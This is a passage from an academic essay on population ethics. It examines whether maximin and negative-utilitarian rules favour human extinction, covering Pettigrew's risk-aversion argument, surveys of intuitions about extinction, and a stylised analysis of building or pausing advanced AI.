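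A negative utilitarian could get the same protection by summing only lifetime welfare levels below 0. Both theories would then rank an empty world above F, D and H, but they would order those three futures differently.

| Future | Sum of all levels below 0 (billions) | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | +5 |
| E | 0 | 0, by convention |
| F | −0.09 | −90 |
| D | −100 | −10 |
| H | −900 | −90 |

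This kind of negative utilitarianism ranks F above D, because F has far fewer bad lives, whereas individual maximin ranks D above F. The difference is alarming if the world ends violently. Suppose that ending the world would leave eight billion people now alive at −89, and that otherwise their lives would be good and the future would be F. The violent end would contain 712 billion points of misery and F only 0.09 billion, so the negative utilitarian ranks F higher. Individual maximin ranks the violent end higher, because its worst-off people are at −89 and the worst-off in F are at −90. Ord's remark about violent means therefore counts more against individual maximin than against a negative utilitarian who counts whole lives.

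### Leaving the empty world unranked

A defender can deny the second premise by saying that an empty world has no worst-off person and so cannot be ranked. Individual maximin then does not imply that extinction would be better than F, and Smart's ruler has no duty to use the weapon.

The ruler has no duty to refrain either. A principle of bringing about better outcomes doesn't apply when neither outcome is better, so the ruler may do as they like, even when the future would be M, or ten billion people at +80. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism requires something wicked. Merely permitting it is less bad, but most people would still expect a theory to imply that something is wrong with the ruler's choice.

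The reply also fails when we count the people who die, because individual maximin ranks the violent end with everyone at −89 above F regardless of how we rank empty worlds.

### What is better and what may be done

Another reply accepts the ranking and rejects the third premise. Individual maximin ranks outcomes but does not require anyone to produce the highest-ranked one by any available means. A defender can combine it with a rule against killing people without their consent. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes this point about views that give priority to reducing suffering. Many philosophers have combined such views with other values that rule out destroying the world.

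Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, develops a theory of this kind, a negative utilitarianism that recognises two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life, and treats the frustration of either as equally bad. Before assigning anyone a duty, Häyry asks whether those affected can govern themselves and, if so, whether they accept the frustration. If humanity chooses to continue despite the suffering this brings, no duty arises, and an individual with a "Big Red Button" is not entitled to press it. If everyone freely chose extinction, the choice would be rational but still not a duty. Where reducing one person's frustration would increase another's, Häyry leaves the decision to further ethical considerations and does not simply minimise the total.

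People alive today probably can't accept suffering on behalf of people who don't yet exist. The million at −90 in F would have had no say. Häyry takes this problem seriously when discussing parenthood, where the child's future suffering creates a strong but not final duty not to reproduce. A critic can ask why the same suffering doesn't count when humanity as a whole decides to go on.

A defender of individual maximin needs a separate rule about acts to provide this protection. Counting the frustration of being killed against one's will as part of the victim's well-being would lower some levels, but it wouldn't help with F. If being killed takes someone from +60 to +40, the lowest level is still far above −90.

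A ban on killing deals with Smart's ruler, but not with extinctions that people merely allow. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone instantly unless one person deflects it. If deflecting it would lead to F, individual maximin ranks the collision higher. The ban on killing doesn't require anyone to deflect the asteroid, so the defender needs a further duty to save people even when saving them makes the outcome worse. The defender can add this duty, but each such addition reduces the ranking's influence on what anyone should do, which raises doubts about its purpose.

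### Rawls's restriction to institutions

Rawls has a stronger defence, because he limited the difference principle to the major institutions of an existing society. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, connects the principle with fair terms of cooperation, under which people gain together relative to a benchmark of equality. Killing everyone does not arrange cooperation among them, and it leaves no least advantaged class that has gained from it. If the difference principle applied to all conduct, it might also forbid most of what people do, since few everyday acts help the worst-off.

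Rawls restricts maximin to institutions, so he isn't open to the charge of favouring world destruction. The restriction doesn't help anyone who uses individual maximin to compare M, D and F, because they are already ranking whole futures by their worst-off member and can't then say that the rule applies only to institutions when extinction comes up.

The boundary is also less clear than it looks. A society's laws can affect whether it survives, for instance through the risks they let people take with dangerous technology. Such laws may be part of the institutions Rawls had in mind, and choosing among them partly means choosing how likely extinction is. Reciprocity helps here because it focuses on the people who cooperate under the laws, but it gives little guidance on the value of a future that might never exist.

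### Accepting the ranking but opposing destruction

Some people accept that no world could be better than an empty one but still oppose destroying this one. Minimalist views of value count only what is bad, such as suffering or unmet needs, and allow no good to offset it. On these views an empty world is perfect, but so is a world full of untroubled lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites Teo Ajantaival, who defends such views, on the difference between what a theory implies in an idealised case and what it recommends in practice.

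In the idealised case, defenders of minimalist views reject the fourth premise. They would end a near-perfect paradise to prevent one person's suffering, if the only choice were between that paradise and nothing. They suggest that people who find this shocking consider instead whether to create such a world where there would otherwise be nothing, which removes any bias towards leaving things as they are. This reversal does make F look less attractive, since creating a million lives of misery for the sake of other people's abundance is grim. But it also removes the killing, which is part of what people object to. And it gives individual maximin little support in the case of a single life at −1, because most people would probably be happy to create that life along with billions of excellent ones.

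In practice, the reply mainly concerns the first premise, because a real attempt at extinction would probably not leave an empty world. Knutsson collects reasons for thinking so:

- If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, and nobody would be left to help them.
- If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that can suffer might evolve again.
- Nuclear war seemingly wouldn't kill everyone, and using pathogens to do it would be extremely difficult.
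- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in a wide range of areas, is a more likely cause of extinction, but it might spread through space and create vastly more sentient beings.

Knutsson adds that people who want to reduce suffering have strong reasons to cooperate with everyone else. Defenders of minimalist views emphasise this. They think a decent future is only a little worse than no future, whereas a terrible one could be enormously worse, so they would rather work with others to prevent the terrible one. Trying to destroy the world would make enemies of the people whose help they need.

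Only some of these reasons carry over to individual maximin. More suffering animals, or an AI that filled space with sentient beings, would matter under the rule only if one of these creatures were worse off than anyone would otherwise have been. Cooperation remains useful, at least where it prevents the most extreme suffering. But all of these reasons depend on circumstances, and none would apply to someone who had Smart's weapon and knew that it would work painlessly and leave nothing behind.

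Utilitarians often add that a good person would develop a character that makes mass killing unthinkable, because people with such a character usually do more good. Knutsson rejects this reply to the objection because the theory would still count the killing as right whenever it has the best results. It might even be best for a few people, such as presidents or dictators, to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances.

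### The infertility pill

The philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a case that isolates the question of whether extinction is bad apart from the killing. Everyone can take a pill that makes their own life as good as possible but leaves them infertile. If everyone takes it, nobody is killed, and humanity ends with the present generation. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) adds numbers to the case. If people don't take the pill, those now alive are at +8 and many future people are at +10. If everyone takes it, those now alive are at +10 and nobody comes after them.

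Individual maximin favours taking the pill, because the lowest level is +10 with it and +8 without it. This result doesn't depend on an empty world, a life below the neutral level or killing, so most of the replies so far don't apply to it. Total value gives the opposite ranking if there would be more than one future person for every five people now alive.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that taking the pill makes things worse, and more generally that human extinction would be "the worst of all practically possible events". His explanation is that possible people matter for their own sakes, that they matter even if they never exist, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. Roberts accepts these three claims but points out that McMahan also needs a fourth, that missing out on existence counts against the world in which the person never exists. Roberts suggests that a loss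 might count against a world only if the person who suffers it exists there.

The difference matters in decisions about having children. A miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, so its loss counts against that world. A happy child who is never born does not exist in the world where the loss occurs, so on Roberts's suggestion the loss does not count. McMahan argues that the two cases are parallel, and that anyone who thinks it is bad to create the miserable child should also think it is bad not to create the happy one. Roberts replies that McMahan assumes what he needs to prove.

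Roberts holds that, other things being equal, extinction makes the world neither better nor worse. Individual maximin gives the same result in the simplest case, where present people are at +10 with or without extinction and future people would also be at +10, because the lowest level is +10 either way.

Both sides of this dispute face difficulties. If missing happy lives never count against a world, the good lives in F can't count against extinction, while the bad ones still count against F. Some philosophers have concluded that a view like this favours extinction, though others dispute that. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, then survival is better even when it makes life much worse for many people, which Roberts finds highly troubling. Taken literally, McMahan's phrase implies that H, with ten billion people at −90, is better than an empty world, provided that H is a practical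 possibility. Someone can reject individual maximin's ranking of F without going that far, by holding that missing good lives count for something and that bad lives can outweigh them.

### How bad people think extinction would be

The fourth premise appeals to a judgement that critics expect everyone to share, and psychologists have tested related judgements. In the first study in Schubert, Caviola and Faber's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), 78 per cent of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. Asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, they answered 6.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143. Across the samples, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within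 a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. On average, people thought extinction was bad even if it was painless, as Smart imagined it.

Schubert and colleagues also asked why people think extinction is bad. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the gap between the second and third outcomes was greater than that between the first and second. Those who said yes were treating extinction as uniquely bad, not just as more deaths. Other groups considered variations. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad in samples of 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

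| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47 | 29 |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77 | 67 |

Without prompting, most people seem to have thought mainly about the victims. That fits a version of the fourth premise on which ending the world is wrong because it kills people, and it somewhat supports the reply that adds a ban on killing. With a utopia at stake, most people thought the lost future mattered more, and a ban on killing doesn't address that loss. The utopia contained no wars or crimes, and nobody was depressed or even sad. No life in it falls below the neutral level, so individual maximin also ranks it above extinction. The study therefore doesn't test the judgement at issue, which concerns a wonderful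 future that includes some terrible lives.

Another set of experiments comes closer. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some constantly having experiences like falling in love and the rest experiences like being tortured. Participants said what share would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. Those asked about happy and unhappy people gave an average answer of about 76 per cent, which allows roughly 240 people in something like constant torture, whereas individual maximin allows none.

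People may have thought of torture as more intense than falling in love. In a further experiment, the researchers told 278 participants that the happy and unhappy experiences were both mild and equally intense. The average fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51. On average, then, people gave suffering only about one and a half times as much weight as happiness. To rank F below an empty world by adding up levels, one would have to give its bad lives nearly 8,900 times as much weight as its good ones.

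In another experiment, 369 participants rated the addition of one person to a world. On a scale where 4 means the world is as good as before, they gave 5.6 for adding a very happy person to an empty world and 2.4 for adding a very unhappy one. This supports treating an empty world as roughly neutral. Only seven people dropped out because they couldn't make sense of the questions or didn't know how to answer, so hardly anyone shared the philosophers' doubt that an empty world can be compared with one that has people in it.

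These are averages from online samples, and popular agreement doesn't make a moral judgement correct. The questions in the 2022 study also concern which worlds are better, not what anyone may do, and Caviola and colleagues note that people often refuse to bring about an outcome they consider better. But the focus on which worlds are better makes the results a bigger problem for individual maximin. If people objected only to the killing, a defender could keep the ranking and forbid the act, but their answers suggest that most of them reject the ranking too.

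### Similar cases for rival theories

Knutsson's main argument is that critics who hold other theories face similar cases. He describes three for traditional utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total value:

- Traditional Utilitarian Elimination: the future would contain more misery than happiness, and someone can painlessly kill everyone.
- Suboptimal Earth: someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, so that the total becomes greater, perhaps only slightly.
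- Suboptimal Paradise: the same choice arises in a paradise with no suffering at all.

Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is justified in all three cases. Knutsson finds this worse than what negative utilitarianism implies, because killing to prevent something bad, such as putting down an injured animal or a police officer shooting an attacker, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. Killing everyone to make room for happier beings does not have that purpose. He concludes that the world destruction objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism.

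Individual maximin does better than total value in Suboptimal Paradise, provided that the people killed still count. If they would have been at +80 but die at +40, and their successors live at +90, the lowest level falls from +80 to +40, so individual maximin rules out the replacement. Suboptimal Earth is less favourable to it. If the future would be F and the successors would all be at +50, individual maximin permits the replacement as long as none of the people killed ends up below −90. This holds even if there is only one successor, whereas total value would require a great many.

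A defender of individual maximin can say that the killing prevents something worse. This excuse has some force when the alternative is H. It is weaker in the paradise with one person at −1, where the rule favours killing billions of happy people to prevent one slightly bad life, and a police officer who reasoned that way would be dangerous.

Knutsson also considers the reply that traditional utilitarianism approves of killing everyone in fewer situations. He answers that "fewer" is unclear until someone explains how to count possible situations. But we can compare individual maximin with total value without counting when the killing would leave an empty world. A sum can be below zero only if at least one of its terms is, so whenever total value ranks an empty world above a future, individual maximin does too. The reverse is false, as F and the paradise with one bad life show. Knutsson's argument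 therefore prevents a supporter of total value from saying that only other theories ever approve of ending the world. But it doesn't make the two rules equally vulnerable, because individual maximin also approves in many other cases, where almost everyone would have had a good life.

Knutsson's own defence of negative utilitarianism would strengthen the objection to individual maximin. He denies that positive well-being exists. When he calls something good for a person, he means only that the person would otherwise have been worse off. If he is right, no life is above the neutral level, and any life with some suffering is below it. The toothache in paradise would then be enough for individual maximin to favour killing everyone, because measuring whole lives avoids that result only if the good in a life can make up for the bad.

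His comparison covers theories that tell people to produce the best outcome and some mixed theories that do so in part. Critics who believe that nobody may kill innocent people, whatever the results, can raise the objection against all of these theories, including those that rank outcomes by total value.

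## Whether maximin over world-states meets the same objection

World-state maximin can favour extinction because of a slight chance of a miserable future, but not because of a few miserable lives when everyone else is doing well.

### When each rule chooses extinction

Suppose one act is certain to lead to E, in which no future people exist. Another lets humanity survive, but either of two futures might follow. The table shows the worst case for each act, first by total value and then by the lowest level that anyone might have, the measure strict double maximin uses.

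| Act | Lowest possible total (billions) | Lowest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction | 0 | 0, by convention |
| Survival, leading to M or F | 50 | −90 |
| Survival, leading to M or D | −100 | −10 |
| Survival, leading to F or H | −900 | −90 |

Suppose survival could lead to either M, a world with modest lives for all, or F, a world with abundance but a miserable minority. World-state maximin chooses survival, while strict double maximin chooses extinction. If survival could instead lead to either F or H, a world where everyone is miserable, both rules choose extinction, even if H has a probability of one in a billion.

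Strict double maximin chooses certain extinction over survival whenever at least one person in a possible world-state would have a life below 0. World-state maximin makes the same choice whenever a possible world-state has a total below 0. A total can be below 0 only if at least one life is below 0, so world-state maximin never chooses extinction where strict double maximin would choose survival.

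The difference is large if one can rule out every future that is bad on the whole, but hardly anyone can. If D or H is possible, world-state maximin favours extinction as firmly as strict double maximin does. Knutsson's cases against traditional utilitarianism involve no uncertainty, so they also apply to world-state maximin.

Counting the people now alive gives world-state maximin some extra protection against choosing extinction. Suppose a painless extinction would reduce the lifetime well-being of each of eight billion people by 20 points, or 160 billion in total, and that their lives would otherwise go the same way in every future. World-state maximin then chooses extinction only if the worst possible total for future people is below −160 billion. D no longer meets that condition, though H still does. Strict double maximin gains much less protection, because the loss of 20 points matters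 only if it leaves someone worse off than anyone might be if humanity survived.

### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a much milder aversion to risk than maximin's. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually argue that such work has the highest expected value.

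Pettigrew's model has four futures. The utility of a future is its total pleasure minus its total pain, where one unit is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² |
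| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

The long happy future contains ten billion people at any time for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ years of life. The long miserable future is equally large, and Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. He takes the happy future to be a hundred times likelier than the miserable one, as longtermists tend to expect.

A donor can keep the money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and improve the future, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. A donation to the Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, and one to the Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion.

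Donating to the Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected utility. It adds about a billion units, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of pleasure. Donating to the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about a billion units.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Pettigrew replaces expected utility with a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It starts from the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to a better one, after shrinking that gain according to how likely the option is to get that far. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the value of the option is

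u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as u₂, P₃ the probability of one at least as good as u₃, and so on. The function r describes an attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = pᵏ with k above 1, better outcomes count for less than their probability and worse ones for more.

Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility favours the gamble, by 50 to 49, but choosing the sure 49 seems reasonable, and the formula ranks it higher for any k above about 1.03. At k = 1.5, which Pettigrew regards as moderate risk aversion, the gamble is worth as much as being sure of seeing about 35 species.

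With the same moderate attitude (k = 1.5), the weight of the long happy future in the donor's problem falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, while the weight of the long miserable future rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The two futures are equally far from zero in value, so the misery now counts almost five times as much as the happiness. The Quiet End Foundation ranks best and the Happy Future Fund worst.

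Pettigrew states this result for k above 1.5, but with his figures the order already reverses at about 1.41. Mogensen compares extinction with survival directly, rather than small changes in their probabilities, and finds that extinction ranks higher once k exceeds about 1.38.

### A three-way tie under pure maximin

As k grows, the rule puts more weight on the worst outcome. Stefánsson points out in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that a maximally risk-averse person judges a gamble only by its worst possible outcome. If utility is total value, judging gambles this way is the same as applying maximin over world-states.

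Maximin over world-states ranks all three options equal, even though the Quiet End Foundation ranks first for every finite k above 1.41. The long miserable future is possible whatever the donor does, so the worst outcome is −10¹⁹ under every option. Giving to the Foundation lowers the probability of that future by about one in a trillion, but probabilities don't affect a maximin ranking. Breaking the tie by the second-worst outcome leaves the options tied, since the same four futures are possible under each.

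World-state maximin therefore doesn't require this donor to hasten extinction, but the view gives the donor no reason to avoid doing so or to support the Happy Future Fund. Most people would want a theory to give reasons against supporting the Foundation, so the tie is a weak defence of world-state maximin.

World-state maximin would rank an act above the three options only if the act ruled out the long miserable future entirely. Certain extinction would do this, raising the worst outcome to 10⁴. A perfect safeguard against the miserable future would too, but if extinction within a century remained possible, the safeguard's worst outcome would also be 10⁴. World-state maximin would then rank the safeguard equal with certain extinction, although the safeguard would almost certainly lead to something far better. To rank higher, the safeguard would have to rule out early extinction as well.

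Strict double maximin is even harder to satisfy. An act that ruled out the long miserable future could still leave one person in agony in the mediocre future, or in the last century before extinction.

Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes changes which outcome is worst, but it may not break the tie. If the donor ignores futures with a probability below one in a million, the miserable future drops out and early extinction becomes the worst outcome under all three options. The options still tie, now at 10⁴, but an act that ruled out early extinction would win. The choice of cutoff therefore determines whether maximin treats extinction as a way to avoid the worst outcome or as the worst outcome itself, which is a large difference to rest on a judgement about what is realistic.

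### The replies Pettigrew considers

One reply is that the model leaves out some of what matters. Pettigrew considers including animals and artificial minds, and answers that they would add suffering to the miserable future as well as pleasure to the happy one. Multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. If the extra minds exist only in the longer futures, the case for the Foundation gets stronger.

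Art, science and philosophy are more promising, because a flourishing world contains them and a miserable world has no corresponding evil. At k = 1.5, the Foundation still ranks higher if these goods multiply the value of the long happy future by up to 2.5, and at k = 1.6, by up to 8. So this reply works for people who are only slightly past the point where the ranking reverses.

Others say that humanity's existence is good in itself, which would add value even to the miserable future. Pettigrew disagrees, because he thinks we value human beings for their potential to create things and care for one another, which they never fulfil in the miserable future. He gives a similar answer to appeals to the wishes of present and past people. He says they want humanity to continue only in a form they would consider good. That seems right about most people's wishes, but someone can think existence has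 value in itself without basing that view on potential.

Changing the probability of extinction does not change the ranking for k of 1.5 or more, even with Ord's estimate of one in six. Assuming that the money also improves whatever future there is makes more difference. Suppose either charity would roughly double the chance of the long happy future and divide the chance of the miserable one by n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund moves ahead almost immediately as n increases. At k = 1.7, the Foundation leads until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still leads when n is 9.

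Pettigrew also answers the complaint that his rule can override what everyone affected wants. The first of two options gives Ann 12 if a coin lands heads and −8 if it lands tails, and gives Bob 0. The second gives Bob the same gamble and Ann a certain 1. Ann is neutral about risk, so she prefers the gamble, which has an expected value of 2 for her. Bob, with k = 1.4, values the gamble at about −0.42, so he prefers 0. Both therefore prefer the first option, but the second has a total one point higher however the coin lands. Expected total value and world-state maximin also override their shared preference, so Pettigrew denies that the complaint is a particular problem for his rule.

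Asked what follows from this, he writes, "I confess, I don't know." He hopes nobody will redirect their donations because of the argument. In the abstract of the version published as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), he predicts that many readers, though not all, will think the result refutes the moral theory behind it. He says he remains agnostic.

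### Whether extinction is the safe option

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, accept the aversion to risk but dispute that extinction is the remedy. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to better futures than to shift it to extinction. Direct work might still achieve less for the same money, since such threats can return over a billion years.

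They also doubt that anyone could end humanity quietly. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children. More realistic methods, such as building weapons for a future war or rushing towards dangerous AI, could leave survivors in a worse world and so raise the probability of misery. Under world-state maximin, an attempt that might fail in this way is no better than leaving humanity alone, and it is worse if it makes possible a future worse than the worst one already possible.

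Mogensen adds that extinction looks riskless in the model only because the model leaves out the animals and AI systems that might outlive us. If misaligned AI takes over, its values will be harder to predict than our own.

His other criticism concerns well-being elsewhere in the universe. Suppose one option adds 2 units of well-being for certain and another has an even chance of adding 1 or 4. A person with k = 2 prefers the certain 2 when nothing else is at stake. But if well-being elsewhere might be 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same person prefers the gamble. Both options are now risky, and the gamble's extra risk has less effect on the overall ranking of outcomes.

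Mogensen applies this to Pettigrew's futures, using a deliberately crude assumption about life on other planets. On this assumption, there is a 60 per cent chance that no such life exists, a 20 per cent chance that it adds 10²⁵ units of well-being, and a 20 per cent chance that it subtracts the same amount. Survival then ranks above extinction for whole-number values of k as high as 21.

If the assumption is roughly right, this answers Pettigrew's argument for almost anyone with ordinary risk aversion. It doesn't help world-state maximin, because the worst case elsewhere is −10²⁵ whether or not humanity survives, and the worst case on Earth still makes survival worse than certain extinction. Stefánsson's example of a medical treatment shows the same difference. Each patient has an even chance of losing 1 unit or gaining 2. With k = 2, a planner would refuse this gamble for one patient but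 should accept it for a hundred patients whose outcomes are independent, because the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04 per cent. A planner using maximin would refuse both, because all hundred patients might lose.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far, Pettigrew's argument applies only to donors who are averse to risk. He uses a story about eight climbers roped together to extend it to everyone. The leader must either lead them down or attempt a dangerous stretch where they would all be injured if she fell. She can't consult the others, but she knows three of the group would descend and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should descend. If he is right, a decision that might harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people seem to be averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who isn't averse to risk might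 have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

The idea comes from Buchak, who holds that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them with the most cautious attitude within reason. *Weighing the risks of climate change* applies this to climate policy, as an alternative to the precautionary principle, while still taking account of the costs of precaution. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. In Pettigrew's formula that is a k of about 2.6, which is well past the point at which the Foundation wins. World-state maximin, which ignores every outcome except the worst, is far outside the limit.

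In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes doesn't support Pettigrew's conclusion. His 2023 paper shows why with an example in which one of a hundred numbered tickets determines the well-being of Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have k = 2. Option A gives each of them a small bonus, set here at 0.005.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
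|---|---|---|---|
| A, Afryea | 2.005 | 5.005 | 0.005 |
| A, Beom-seok | 0.005 | 2.005 | 2.005 |
| B, Afryea | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Afryea values B at 2 and A at about 1.995. Beom-seok values B at 0.05 and A at about 0.03. Both want B, but A has the higher total whichever ticket comes up, so Pettigrew's rule selects A, as does world-state maximin. Mogensen objects that nobody can justify a cautious rule by appealing to respect for Afryea and Beom-seok and then use it to impose an option neither of them wants. He doesn't say that choosing A is wrong; that claim would assume that utilitarianism is false.

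Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we must justify to people our choice of an attitude to risk, not the act itself. Utilitarianism says which outcomes are good but leaves open how much risk to take, just as it leaves open which of several reasonable probability estimates to use. We can therefore choose attitudes to risk that the people affected would accept, without changing our view of what is good. Afryea and Beom-seok may then prefer another option, but only because each is thinking of their own well-being and we are thinking of the total.

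Mogensen answers that if only good outcomes matter, there is no reason to favour one reasonable attitude over another, so the duty to defer must come from some other moral idea. An idea of respect strong enough to require deference would surely also count against overriding what both people want. This seems right, because telling Afryea that we used her own attitude to risk does little to justify the choice when any other attitude would have led to the same one.

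A principle that did respect both people would first work out how good each option is for each person, given that person's attitude to risk, and then combine the results. Like the ex ante method, it fails when someone might never exist. One could assess people's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, but then adding a life worth living can make an option worse. In a case Mogensen credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, adding someone called Csaba, who has a life worth living, to one circumstance lowers the option's value from 6.67 to 4.56, even though nobody else's well-being changes.

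Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we need to defer at all. They think that if the climbers' leader should descend, it is because people object to imposing serious risks of harm without consent. That also explains why it seems fine to give a friend a raffle ticket without asking about their attitude to risk.

They add that our choices can affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. Suppose a couple could have a child now who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or they could wait and have a different child who would grow up to love risk and be certain to have a satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude would favour having waited, and the bold child's would favour having taken the gamble, so whichever child they have, deferring to that child's attitude implies that they chose wrongly.

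If deference fails, nobody has to adopt a cautious rule on behalf of future people. But a donor may still be cautious on their own account, and for that donor Pettigrew's original argument depends entirely on whether his model of the four futures is right.

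## Building or pausing AI under each rule

A government deciding whether companies may build more advanced AI can let them build or make them pause. Neither option leads to a single certain outcome, such as extinction, and either might end badly. The five futures can represent the possible results. The combinations below are invented to test the rules and are not forecasts.

### When a pause might end in dictatorship

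Suppose building leads to either abundance with a miserable minority (F) or human extinction (E). Pausing leads to either modest lives for everyone (M) or a permanent dictatorship (D), perhaps because whoever enforces the pause uses existing AI to stay in power.

| Act | Lowest possible total (billions) | Lowest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 0, in E | −90, in F |
| Pausing | −100, in D | −10, in D |

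World-state maximin selects building, because 0 is higher than −100 billion, while strict double maximin selects pausing, because −10 is higher than −90. The value of the empty world, E, does not affect strict double maximin's choice. The lowest level under building is already −90, in F, and a value for E could only leave it there or lower it.

World-state maximin selects building because extinction, the worst result of building, ranks above dictatorship. Strict double maximin rejects building because of F, the future that developers hope for, and would reject it even with a perfect safeguard against extinction. People who oppose building because it might kill everyone may welcome that conclusion, but they oppose building for a different reason.

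Someone who maximises expected total value needs probabilities. If a pause has a 1 per cent chance of ending in D and otherwise leads to M, its expected total is 48.5 billion. Building is then better if the chance of abundance is above about 6 per cent. World-state maximin selects building even if that chance is one in a billion.

Small changes to the possible results can reverse these answers. If a pause could not end in dictatorship, its only result would be M, and both rules would select it. If abundance reached everybody, so that building led to either extinction or ten billion people at +80, world-state maximin would still select building. Strict double maximin would select building if the empty world, E, counted as neutral or as plus infinity, and pausing if E counted as minus infinity.

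### When building might bring something worse than extinction

If building could also result in H, in which ten billion people are at −90, the lowest total under building would fall from 0 to −900 billion, and world-state maximin would switch to pausing. Strict double maximin would still select pausing, because the lowest individual level under building was already −90.

The rules now agree, but world-state maximin's answer depends entirely on including H, however unlikely H is.

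H might also follow a pause, for instance if a hostile state kept building AI in secret. Both rules would then rank the options equally. Strict double maximin produces such ties more easily, because a single person at −90 at any time after a pause would be enough. Any pause that leaves humanity with a long future probably carries some chance of that, so in a realistic choice strict double maximin may give little reason for or against a pause.

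### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin is easiest to defend when nobody has a basis for assigning probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. AI catastrophe may be such a case, since it would be a new kind of event with no past frequencies.

Economists have often objected that maximin suits only people with an unlimited aversion to risk. That objection depends on knowing the odds. It is absurdly cautious to turn down a 99.9999 per cent chance of a wonderful life to avoid a tiny chance of disaster, but someone who has no idea of the odds isn't making that trade. Milton Friedman, following Savage, answered that people always act as if they assigned probabilities. An observer can infer odds from someone's choices, but that doesn't show that the odds have any basis or that a government should rely on them.

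A better objection is that complete ignorance is rare. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a range. Suppose everyone accepts that building has at most a 10 per cent chance of leading to H and at most a 50 per cent chance of leading to extinction, and that it otherwise leads to F. The lowest expected total for building within these limits is about 230 billion, while pausing yields at most 50 billion. Gilboa and Schmeidler's min-of-means rule, which compares these lowest expected totals, would therefore select building, whereas world-state maximin selects pausing.

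If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice, nearly every rule recommends it and maximin adds little. But ruling out the worst results of AI would probably mean sacrificing a great deal of health, safety and income. Other threats also have unknown odds, and a society that spent heavily on removing every such threat could have nothing left for serious harms that it knows are likely.

Even without probabilities, a regulator can ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what it would give up to avoid it. When building could lead to F or E, it has both the better worst total and the better best total, so by that measure both a cautious and an ambitious regulator would favour building. Once H is possible, pausing raises the worst total by 800 billion but lowers the best total by about 750 billion. These figures are close enough that neither choice is obviously better.

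A pause that delays abundance without preventing it would be much easier to defend. If its best result were 700 billion instead of 50 billion, avoiding H would lower the best result by only about 100 billion. Strong precautions against AI catastrophe are reasonable when the worst case without them is far worse and the precautions don't bring extreme losses. But a pause that might end in dictatorship (D) doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, which is a problem both for this argument and for meeting Rawls's conditions for using maximin.

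### Counting only people alive today

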